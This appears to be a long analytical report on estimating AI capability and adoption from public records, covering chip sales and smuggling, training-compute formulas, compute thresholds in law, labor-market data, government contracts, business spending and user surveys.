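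A lab needs chips whether it hides a data center or rents computers in someone else's, and those chips leave separate records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have a known owner. They expect that much of the remainder can be traced too, which would leave about a million chips in total for any hidden data centers.

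## Chip sales, trade records and training compute

Most AI chips show up in company accounts. A chip designer records the sale, its suppliers record the parts, and the buyer records the expense. Many of these companies are publicly traded and must publish audited figures, so outsiders can estimate how many chips exist and who owns them, including chips in buildings that haven't been identified in satellite images. Estimating how much computing went into a particular model is much harder.

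### From revenue to chips

The basic way to estimate chip sales is to divide a chipmaker's revenue from each type of chip by that chip's average price. Suppose a chipmaker called Basalt reports $26 billion in quarterly sales of AI chips. Basalt doesn't say how much came from its new chip, which costs about $35,000, and how much from its old one, which costs about $25,000. Analysts who talk to its customers think the new chip brought in 70% of the revenue. That gives 520,000 new chips and 312,000 old ones. If a new chip equals 2.5 Nvidia H100s and an old one equals one, Basalt sold about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If new chips actually sold for $42,000, the total would be 1.4 million. Revenue is the most reliable of these numbers. Prices are less certain because large customers negotiate in private.

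Researchers can check chip sales estimates against how much suppliers can produce. An advanced AI chip needs part of a silicon wafer, stacks of fast memory and a packaging process that joins them, and few companies supply any of these. Epoch AI estimates how much of each the leading chip designers consume. If Basalt's suppliers could package only 700,000 chips that quarter, the estimate of 832,000 would be too high, unless Basalt was also selling from stock.

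Suppliers' records matter most for chips that the designer keeps. Google uses many of its own TPU chips, and those never appear as sales. But Google pays Broadcom to help make them, which is how Epoch AI could report that TPU shipments, measured by computing power, had doubled in one quarter.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter by all chipmakers has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, according to Epoch's *Data Insights*. The capacity sold exceeds the capacity in use, because a chip can wait months for a building with enough power.

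Analysts use the buyers' accounts to find out who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. However, owners often rent their chips to others. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the leading labs, including those inside Google and Meta, probably use less than half of the world total.

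A lab's spending gives a rough idea of how many chips it rents. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the whole amount went on renting chips at $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, it would pay for about 2.3 million of them running continuously, or 1.5 million at $3 per hour. Both prices are illustrative, and labs rarely disclose what they pay.

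### Servers that only one country recorded

Sales figures don't always show where a chip ends up. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. US export rules bar sales of the best chips to China, so chips smuggled there are likely to be counted in the wrong country.

Trade records can expose some of this, because a shipment between two countries should appear twice, as one country's export and the other's import. Juniewicz compared the two sets of records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China's figures show $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, but Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The imports cost $80,000 to $150,000 per server, which Epoch AI describes as AI server prices. At those prices, the $3.2 billion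 gap would be 21,000 to 40,000 servers.

The mismatch is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, as Epoch acknowledges. Customs offices often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they go next. If a server is made in Malaysia and sold through a warehouse in Singapore, China could therefore record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore, even if every declaration is honest. The price also doesn't identify the chips inside, and for much of that period Nvidia could legally sell China a weaker AI chip, the H20.

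A seizure in October 2026 shows how smuggling could produce such a gap. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the servers were being shipped between two Asian countries, falsely described as electric components. If such a shipment got through and the buyer declared it correctly, the import would have no matching export. If the buyer lied as well, neither country would record any servers, and comparing their trade records would not reveal the smuggling. The seized shipment was worth about 0.4% of the $3.2 billion.

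### Two ways to estimate training compute

Estimating how much compute a lab used to train a model requires more than a count of its chips. The two standard methods start from different information.

The first uses the model's size and the amount of text it learned from:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training uses roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and roughly four more to calculate how to improve the model. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those active parameters. A model with 40 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers of open-weight models often publish both numbers, so anyone can do the calculation, but the leading labs usually publish neither. The formula covers only pretraining, the first stage,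 in which a model learns to predict text. Later reinforcement learning needs a separate estimate.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training work. The rest is lost to waiting for data and other delays. An H100 can do at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilization, 100,000 H100-equivalents do about 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so they reach 10²⁶ operations in about 20 days. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise, an H100 is half as fast, so the same run takes about 39 days. An outsider who doesn't know which format the lab used can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

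The length of the training run is also uncertain. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. In nine months, those 100,000 H100-equivalents could do about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, 14 times as many as in the 20-day run.

Hardware therefore sets an upper limit on training compute. It can't be used to work out how much compute went into one model, because the same chips also serve customers, train other models and run experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI saying that labs use a lot of compute to find out which training methods work best. Training one model can take far less compute than the limit. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 47 million H100-hours under the assumptions above, which would cost about $94 million at $2 an hour. That is roughly 1% of what Anthropic spent in the third quarter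 of 2026.

### Anthropic's correction

Outsiders can rarely check their estimates of training compute against a lab's own account. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave one in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

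One of the estimates came from Vladimir Nesov, who publishes guesses about training compute on the forum LessWrong. Nesov had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In a reply on backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov revised the inputs after Kaplan's statement:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
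| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute by the first formula | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |

The estimate fell by a factor of four, although no single input changed by more than a factor of two. An error in model size affects the estimate twice, because analysts usually assume that a larger model was also trained on more text. Nesov chose the new inputs to fit Kaplan's statement, so the revised estimate isn't evidence for that statement.

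Estimates for the largest models may still be right, because Kaplan wrote only about "most" Claude models. Nesov thinks Claude Mythos and Fable probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong page, estimates about 10²⁷ for Mythos. It uses the hardware formula and assumes about 200,000 H100s or their equivalent, running for three months at 40% utilization.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, at least 25 times as many as most of that year's Claude models.

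Anthropic had made a similar correction before. Willison quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor whom the company contacted after he wrote about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. Anthropic said the model would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. The cost fits the rental calculation above, which puts a 10²⁶ FLOP run at about $94 million.

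Kaplan's correction is also self-reported. Anthropic has reasons to prefer low figures, since they make its researchers look efficient and can keep a model below a legal threshold. Outsiders can't test the claim against Anthropic's hardware, because 10²⁶ is far below the most that hardware could perform. A list giving a figure for each model would be easier to check against prices and speeds, and easier for a former employee to contradict.

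According to backslashN, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified on Twitter that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. But Nesov suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned from the output of a larger model, Mythos 5, a process called distillation. If so, a low figure for Opus 4.8 could be accurate and still leave out most of the computing that its abilities depended on.

### Better methods and falling prices

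If some of the best models of 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations, training compute has become a weaker guide to capability. Grok 4 was an earlier sign of this. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but that testers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

The main reason is that labs keep finding better ways to train. Ho and colleagues, whose capability scale is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a capability that took 6 × 10²⁶ operations to reach one year takes about 10²⁶ the next. If computing also grows fivefold a year, the combined effect is equivalent to a 30-fold increase in computing, and better methods account for slightly more than half of it on a logarithmic scale. Kaplan goes further, saying that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth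 in capability in recent years.

The sixfold estimate relies on figures for how much computing each model used, a weakness that Kaplan's correction makes more serious. If public figures for recent closed models are too high, those models got more from each operation, and efficiency has improved faster than the sixfold estimate.

Many new methods help large training runs more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In a hypothetical example, one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. A small developer that copies a frontier lab's methods may therefore get much less than a sixfold gain.

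Outsiders can use prices to measure progress without knowing anything about training. A researcher picks a benchmark score, finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and multiplies the number of tokens that model used by the price per token. Epoch AI reports that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, or about 13-fold a year.

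How quickly AI prices fall depends heavily on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell about 5- to 10-fold a year from April 2024 to late 2025 for the models that offered the best value. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

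A falling price can also reflect cheaper chips or thinner profit margins. To separate out these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, because competition between hosts should keep their prices close to cost. They then adjusted for the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. This estimate is for the efficiency of running a model, so it doesn't contradict the sixfold estimate for training.

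A lab could distort the price signal by selling below cost to win customers. Tuning a cheap model for a benchmark also distorts it, because the model may match an older model's score without being as useful.

A given level of performance gets cheaper over time, but the best results do not. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark had stayed flat or risen. This is partly because some capability now comes from the computing a model does when it answers a question. Measures of training compute don't include that computing.

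### Rules that count operations

Several laws use training compute to decide which models get extra scrutiny. Epoch AI notes that the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks". California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 53 with two other state laws that also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

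If Kaplan is right, some Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were not frontier models under California's definition. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained one model above the threshold, which it probably has. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for each new frontier model, so it wouldn't require reports for models below the threshold. Anthropic may publish them anyway, as it did before the law existed.

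A fixed compute threshold also exempts increasingly capable models as methods improve. California adopted a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in September 2025. If the computing needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer could match a model trained at that threshold with about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations by December 2026. Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but then many developers who had used a lot of computing with poor methods, and whose models had little capability, would have the same duties as the developers of the best models.

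Outsiders can't reliably enforce the 10²⁶ line either. Nesov's two guesses for the Opus 4 models fall on opposite sides of it, and both were reasonable given what was public at the time. A regulator that needs to know which side a model is on will usually have to ask the lab or inspect its records.

The commenter backslashN thinks Kaplan's statement is bad news for most proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large groups of chips. One of them, Plan A, would make new training methods public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every site large enough to use them. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A's designers assumed, so a pause in development couldn't last as long.

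According to Nesov, the answer depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and the methods of 2026 are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is about the smallest that satellites reliably detect. At 30% utilization, it would need about 195 days to do 10²⁶ operations. A site a tenth of that size would need more than five years, so a secret project there would be impractical. After one more year of sixfold improvement, the larger site could get the same result in 33 days and the smaller one in about 11 months. Davidson's point about scale suggests that small sites would gain less, but nobody outside the labs has good data on how much less.

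## Job postings, public contracts and company spending

Labs leave records that outsiders can read when they hire people, sell to governments and collect payments from other companies. These records are evidence of what a lab is planning, who is buying its products, and whether AI is changing employment outside the labs, but they don't measure how capable a model is.

### Labs' own job postings

Anyone can save a lab's careers page every day and count the openings by team and location. A cluster of openings for chip designers can reveal a hardware project before the lab announces it. Openings that require a government security clearance suggest classified work, and a careers page that shrinks for several months may mean slower hiring. A posting is an early sign of a lab's plans because it usually appears months before the new hire starts work.

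Job postings are weak evidence of a lab's hiring, because an advertisement costs almost nothing and doesn't oblige the lab to hire anyone. A lab can leave an old posting up to collect résumés, hire twenty people through one posting, or fill a job without advertising it. A lab that wanted to look serious about security could post 30 security jobs and fill none of them.

Staff profiles on sites such as LinkedIn help show whether a lab filled the jobs it advertised. Suppose a lab called Larch advertises 30 security jobs in January. By September, 11 people list new security jobs at Larch and four of its previous security staff list new employers, a net gain of seven. That count misses people who have no profile or update it late, and security staff may be more private than most. Profiles are harder to fake than postings because people would have to misstate their own careers in public, but Larch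 could still inflate the count by giving existing engineers security titles.

### Postings and payrolls across the economy

Researchers use the same kinds of records on a much larger scale to look for AI's effect on jobs. A report from the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, drew on hundreds of millions of job postings and the career histories of 65 million American workers.

In November 2026 the Institute and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth implied. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes how the researchers extended the 2005–19 growth path to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, and subtracted the actual number, about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy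 has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from workers companies never hired rather than from layoffs.

The size of the gap depends on the assumed growth path. If white-collar growth had slowed by about 0.7 percentage points a year after 2019, for any reason, there would be no gap. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may be part of the cause.

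The timing also makes it very unlikely that AI started the job losses in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, though it may have prolonged them. The Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) dates the losses to late 2022, about when ChatGPT came out. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in September 2023 only 3.7% of businesses told the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services.

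Job postings give a little more support to the AI explanation. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries where AI use is widespread, while it hardly changed across the whole economy. But that average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, which was probably strongest in some of the same industries.

The study's sponsors also have their own interests. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US started with more than $500 million for training and similar programs, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

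Attributing lost jobs to AI requires comparing workers exposed to it with similar workers who aren't. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) does this using monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for shocks to each firm. If high interest rates make a company cut hiring equally in exposed and unexposed jobs, for example, the controls remove that effect. Overhiring of junior programmers in 2021 could still produce the same pattern, but the result held when the study excluded technology firms. This is better evidence of an effect on young workers than the 1.5 million figure, though the records end in September 2025.

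Other studies seem to contradict this. In *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, Kharazian (2026) joined payment data from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, to workforce records for more than 21,000 US firms. Firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10%, including in entry-level jobs. But growing firms have more money for new software, so the growth may have come before the AI adoption. Ramp also sells its services to the kind of company it studied.

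In the Census Bureau's survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of answers reported that AI had no effect on the business's employment over the previous six months, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment over three years. Both surveys may miss hiring that AI prevented, because a manager who would have hired two more graduates without AI can honestly answer that employment hasn't changed.

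### Public contracts

Governments publish records of much of what they buy. US agencies post tender notices, which invite companies to bid, on SAM.gov, and anyone can search the resulting contracts at USAspending.gov. The European Union publishes its larger tenders in Tenders Electronic Daily. A tender can show what an agency wants before any supplier has built it, and a contract lists the supplier, the amount and usually the purpose.

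A contract's announced value can be much larger than the amount the government has committed. In June 2025 the US Defense Department announced an agreement with OpenAI for prototype AI systems, worth up to $200 million, with just under $2 million committed at signing. Adding up such ceilings would greatly overestimate what the government was spending on AI. The announcement came out promptly, but the Defense Department's entries normally reach the public database after a 90-day delay.

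Spending records can understate AI use when prices are very low. In August 2025 OpenAI offered its business version of ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, so an agency could give the product to its entire staff with almost no change in its recorded spending.

Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of what they use AI for, including uses that involve no separate purchase and so may not show up in contract records. The agencies write these lists themselves, however, and the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish theirs. An entry for a chatbot also doesn't show how many people use it.

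Outsiders can learn a lot from Chinese military tenders, though much stays hidden. *Silicon Twist* (2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined purchasing records that Chinese military units and state-owned defense companies published over eight months of 2020. The researchers identified 97 AI chips in the records, nearly all designed by American companies such as Nvidia, a finding they could not have drawn from export rules or official speeches.

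The figure of 97 does not measure how many chips the Chinese military bought, because classified purchases don't appear in public records and a contract for a complete system may not name the chips inside. The buyers also got chips through Chinese intermediaries, so the chip designers' sales records may not show a military customer.

Resale also hides government purchases in the United States. An agency may buy a lab's model through a cloud company or software reseller, and the contract then names that company. Searching the contract database for "Anthropic" or "OpenAI" therefore finds only some of the government's purchases of their products. A contract is hard to fake because it needs a government's cooperation, but a lab can easily advertise the contract's maximum value and leave out the amount the government has committed to spend.

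### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about their use of AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The survey covers 1.2 million businesses and goes to 200,000 of them every two weeks, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that about 20,000 typically reply. A table of Census results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that 25.0% said they had used AI in some part of the business in the survey for the two weeks to November 1, 2026.

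In the Ramp AI Index, a business counts as an adopter in any month in which it pays for an AI product through Ramp. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) puts adoption at 56.8% in October 2026, more than twice the Census figure for almost the same period.

One reason for the gap is that the two measures cover different businesses. The Census sample represents US employers, most of them very small. The index covers more than 85,000 businesses that chose to use Ramp (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026), which are probably more comfortable than most with new software. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) opens by saying that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September, but the figure covers only Ramp's customers.

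An unusual mix of industries in Ramp's sample can't explain the whole difference. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use in the information sector, which includes software, at 39.7% in May. Even a sample made up entirely of typical information companies would have fallen well short of the 50.4% that Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) gave for March.

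Company size also matters, especially when a survey counts workers rather than firms. Allen shows that 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, while firms with at least 250 employ 56% of workers. In Willison's averages of recent Census results, adoption is between 21% and 24% for firms with fewer than 50 employees and 40.7% for those with 250 or more. These rates average about 23% when every firm counts equally and about 34% when firms are weighted by number of employees. A survey of executives in November 2025 put the employee-weighted rate at 78%, so size can't account for most of that gap either.

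Survey wording has a large effect on reported AI use. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. When it began asking about "any of its business functions", the rate immediately rose to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to uses such as marketing and administration that the old question had missed. The main European survey shows companies a list of eight AI technologies. Using the European relationship between the two kinds of question, the St. Louis Fed projected that 34% of US firms would have been using AI for any purpose in early 2025, twice the rate recorded with the new question later that year. Part of the difference may be that a list reminds people of tools they had forgotten.

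Improving a survey question also breaks the continuity of the results. According to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the change because the Bureau would have to restart its series. In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again to comply with an executive order, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The measured rate went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%. With 20,000 replies, chance could easily produce a change of 0.4 points between two surveys, so the new name has had no clear effect so far.

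Finally, Ramp measures whether a firm pays for AI, while the Census survey measures whether it uses AI. A 12-person architecture firm that pays $20 a month for a chatbot nobody opens is an adopter in Ramp's data, but its owner should answer no to the Census question. If the firm cancels the subscription and its staff use a free chatbot every day, both results reverse. Ramp's data also miss AI features inside other software. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* says that better tracking of one kind of purchase raised Google's measured adoption from between 1% and 2% to about 4%, and that the new figure probably still leaves out many businesses that get Google's models free with their office software. The person who fills in the Census survey may not know what colleagues use, and about one respondent in ten answers "do not know".

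Some definitions of an adopter don't allow the adoption rate to fall. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* counts a business as an adopter forever once it has paid for AI, and counts current users separately.

The two measures still agree fairly well on growth. Ramp's rate rose by 6.4 percentage points from March to October 2026, and the Census rate rose by 5.9 from late March to November 1. The Census survey is the better source for the share of US businesses that use AI, and 25% is more likely to be too low than too high. Ramp's index is more useful for seeing which labs businesses pay.

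### How much businesses spend

Adoption rates count a company with one subscription the same as a company that spends millions. Kharazian reports that the top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI in October, while the median firm spent $16.32. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab's sales could therefore double with almost no change in adoption.

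When prices are falling, spending is also a poor guide to how much AI companies use. Ramp's customers spent 1.65% more on AI in October than in September, while the average price per million tokens fell 21% in a month. If both figures cover about the same purchases, the number of tokens rose by more than a quarter.

Ramp published its October figures on November 11, but such early figures can change. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that spending per employee among the top 1% fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Ramp had first put July at about $7,400 and raised it when late transactions arrived. Compared with that first estimate, August was down less than 3%. Comparing a revised month with an unrevised one can make steady spending look like a decline. The top 1% is also a small group, so its figures can change a lot from month to month.

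Researchers can test claims about how businesses use AI against detailed spending records. If agents worked around the clock without people, token use should be fairly even across the week. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) finds that token use falls sharply at weekends, as card spending does. This is good evidence that most business use still follows people's working hours. It doesn't show how closely anyone supervises the agents, since a person can start one on a weekday morning and leave it to work alone until the evening.

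Payment companies can also measure what AI sellers receive. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) tracks payments to nearly 20,000 AI businesses through the payment company Stripe. Their combined revenue, measured for the same businesses over time, rose 103% in the year to November 8, but the typical business grew 41%. Because the index limits the weight of any one company, it measures the industry better than it measures the largest labs. Surveys of individuals cover the free and personal use that company payments miss, and audited filings are a better check on a lab's total revenue.

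Because any payment counts as adoption in payment data, a lab could raise its adoption rate by selling $1 subscriptions, but this would barely change total spending.

| Record | Quantity measured | Delay | Main bias | Cost of faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs' job postings and staff profiles | Jobs a lab says it wants to fill, and people who say they joined | Postings appear months before a hire; profiles often lag behind it | Unfilled postings and missing profiles | Almost nothing for postings; more for profiles |
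| Postings and payrolls across the economy | Openings and jobs by industry, occupation or age | Weeks for the data, often months for a study | Other causes of weak hiring can look like AI | Very high, because many employers would have to take part |
| Public contracts | Government commitments to named suppliers | Days for announcements; about 90 days for US defense entries in the database | Secret purchases and resale | High for a contract; low for advertising its ceiling |
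| Business spending, with the Census survey as a check | Share of businesses paying for or reporting AI, and the amount paid | About 11 days for Ramp and 18 for Census | Ramp's unusual customers; the wording of the Census question | Low for Ramp's adoption rate; high for total spending |

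## Use of AI measured from the users' side

Payment records miss people who use AI for free or on someone else's subscription. To count them, researchers can survey the public, record what panel members do online, or collect chats that people agree to share. They can also get data from companies that route requests to AI models, or look for traces of AI in public code and papers. Each method covers different people, and even together they miss some uses of AI.

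### Surveys

In March 2026, the polling company Ipsos interviewed 2,021 US adults for Epoch AI. Half said they had used an AI service in the past week (*Half of Americans report using AI services*, Ipsos, 2026). Ipsos gives a margin of error of 2.2 points. It recruits its panel by sampling home addresses, so enthusiasts can't sign themselves up.

The share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. If the August sample was about as large as the March one, chance could explain a change of only about 2 points. But nobody can extend that series exactly, because in October Epoch AI made "5 or more days" the highest answer. *Polling on AI usage* (Epoch AI, 2026) warns that such changes may affect what people report. Epoch plans to ask the same core questions every month.

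The Pew Research Center found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% a year earlier, according to Windows Report's *AI Goes Mainstream as 49% of U.S. Adults Use Chatbots*. The similarity to Ipsos's figure may be a coincidence, because Ipsos counted only people who had used AI in the past week.

Surveys of AI use depend on what people remember and admit. An employee whose company forbids chatbots has a reason to deny using them, even anonymously. Other respondents click without reading, so Ipsos includes a made-up service in its list of AI services and removes anyone who claims to use it.

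### Browsing panels

Analysts can measure AI use from records of which sites people visit, which do not depend on people's memory. OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses estimates from Similarweb, a web traffic company, to calculate the share of the population that visited ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in a month, counting each person once even if they visited more than one site. The average across the countries in the Global Partnership on AI rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. Singapore had the highest rate, which rose from 36% to 63%.

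Counting people who use several AI sites only once makes a large difference. In a country of 10 million people, ChatGPT might have 2.4 million visitors, Gemini 0.9 million and Claude 0.3 million. The total is 3.6 million, or 36% of the population, but if 0.8 million of those are people already counted at another site, the true rate is 28%. Similarweb has to estimate this overlap, which is especially hard when someone uses a phone at home and a computer at work.

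People who agree to let a company record their browsing probably care less about privacy than average, and many employers wouldn't allow the recording on a work laptop. The OECD measure also leaves out both AI built into other software and requests that programs send directly to a model. When an AI agent browses from a panel member's computer, its visits can look like that person's.

### Shared chats

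Browsing records don't show what people ask, so researchers need the conversations themselves. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations. The study used a language model to assign each conversation one of 28 main subjects, based on the user's side of it.

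Health was the largest category, with 10.2% of conversations. But when a classifier checked every conversation for any health content, including emotional support, the share was 22%. Anyone comparing two studies of chatbot use has to check how each one counted topics.

Chats also show behavior that people might misreport in a survey. Rutgers researchers found that users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%.

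A person who shares a chat can consent for themselves but not for a relative whose illness they describe. Rutgers publishes only totals, which protects both people but prevents outsiders from reading a sample of conversations to check the classifier. Data companies also sell chat records, sometimes from people who agreed to a browser extension's terms without reading them.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using metadata, such as the time of a message, instead of the text. Epoch AI built its ChatGPT Usage explorer on metadata from 8.3 million messages. ChatGPT was already receiving over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, so the sample equals about five minutes of traffic at that rate. The size of the sample matters less than who sent the messages and how they came to share them. A few thousand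 randomly chosen people would represent the public better than millions of messages from enthusiasts.

### Correcting a panel with too many heavy users

Suppose heavy users make up 40% of a panel and send 60 messages a week each, while the other 60% send 5 each. The panel's average is 27 messages a week. A good survey then shows that heavy users are only 20% of the population, half their share of the panel.

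The usual correction gives each group a weight equal to its share of the population divided by its share of the panel. That is 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.5 for heavy users and 0.80 ÷ 0.60 = 1.33 for everyone else. The corrected average is

(400 × 0.5 × 60 + 600 × 1.33 × 5) ÷ 1,000 = 16 messages a week

The uncorrected figure was therefore about 69% too high. Weighting reduces precision somewhat, because some people's answers count more than others'. The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, a formula that Epoch AI also uses for its polls. Here it is 857, so the weighted panel is about as precise as an evenly weighted panel of 857 people.

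The correction is only as accurate as the survey it relies on. If heavy users were really 25% of the population, the right answer would be almost 19. The correction also assumes that heavy users in the panel behave like those outside it. A lawyer who discusses clients with a chatbot is unlikely to share those chats, and giving more weight to a student's chats doesn't make up for that.

Weighting can't correct for a group that has no members in the panel. A bank's employees usually can't donate conversations from the bank's account, and if the bank runs agents overnight, there is no person typing who could join a panel. People who use unreleased models inside a lab can't share their chats either. These uses could be very large, since a few heavy spenders dominate Ramp's payment data.

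### Companies that route requests

Some of the missing use by programs and agents passes through intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. OpenRouter had over 5 million developers and offered more than 300 models from over 60 providers. According to OpenRouter's *The 2025 State of AI Report*, the study used metadata from about a year of requests.

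An intermediary such as OpenRouter can compare rival models using the same records, which no single lab can do. But its customers mostly want to switch between models. A company that uses only Claude has little need for OpenRouter and may get a better price from Anthropic directly, so open-weight models probably have a larger share on OpenRouter than elsewhere. OpenRouter's traffic also grows when it attracts customers from competitors, even if total AI use stays the same. Both organizations behind the study benefit if OpenRouter looks important.

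The developers agreed to OpenRouter's terms, but the people who use their apps may never have heard of the company. Using metadata protects those people better than reading their prompts would, but it limits what researchers can learn about them.

### Checking the labs' own figures

OpenAI reported over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025. A "user" in such figures usually means an account, and *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* points out that one person can have several accounts with different email addresses.

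Changing the period has a larger effect. If 100 million people use a chatbot every week and another 100 million use it on one random day a month, the lab has 200 million monthly users but only about 123 million weekly ones. If it reported weekly users last year and monthly users this year, it could announce growth of more than 60% without gaining any users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* clearly defines users as adults active in the seven days before the first of each month, so any change to the definition would be easy to notice.

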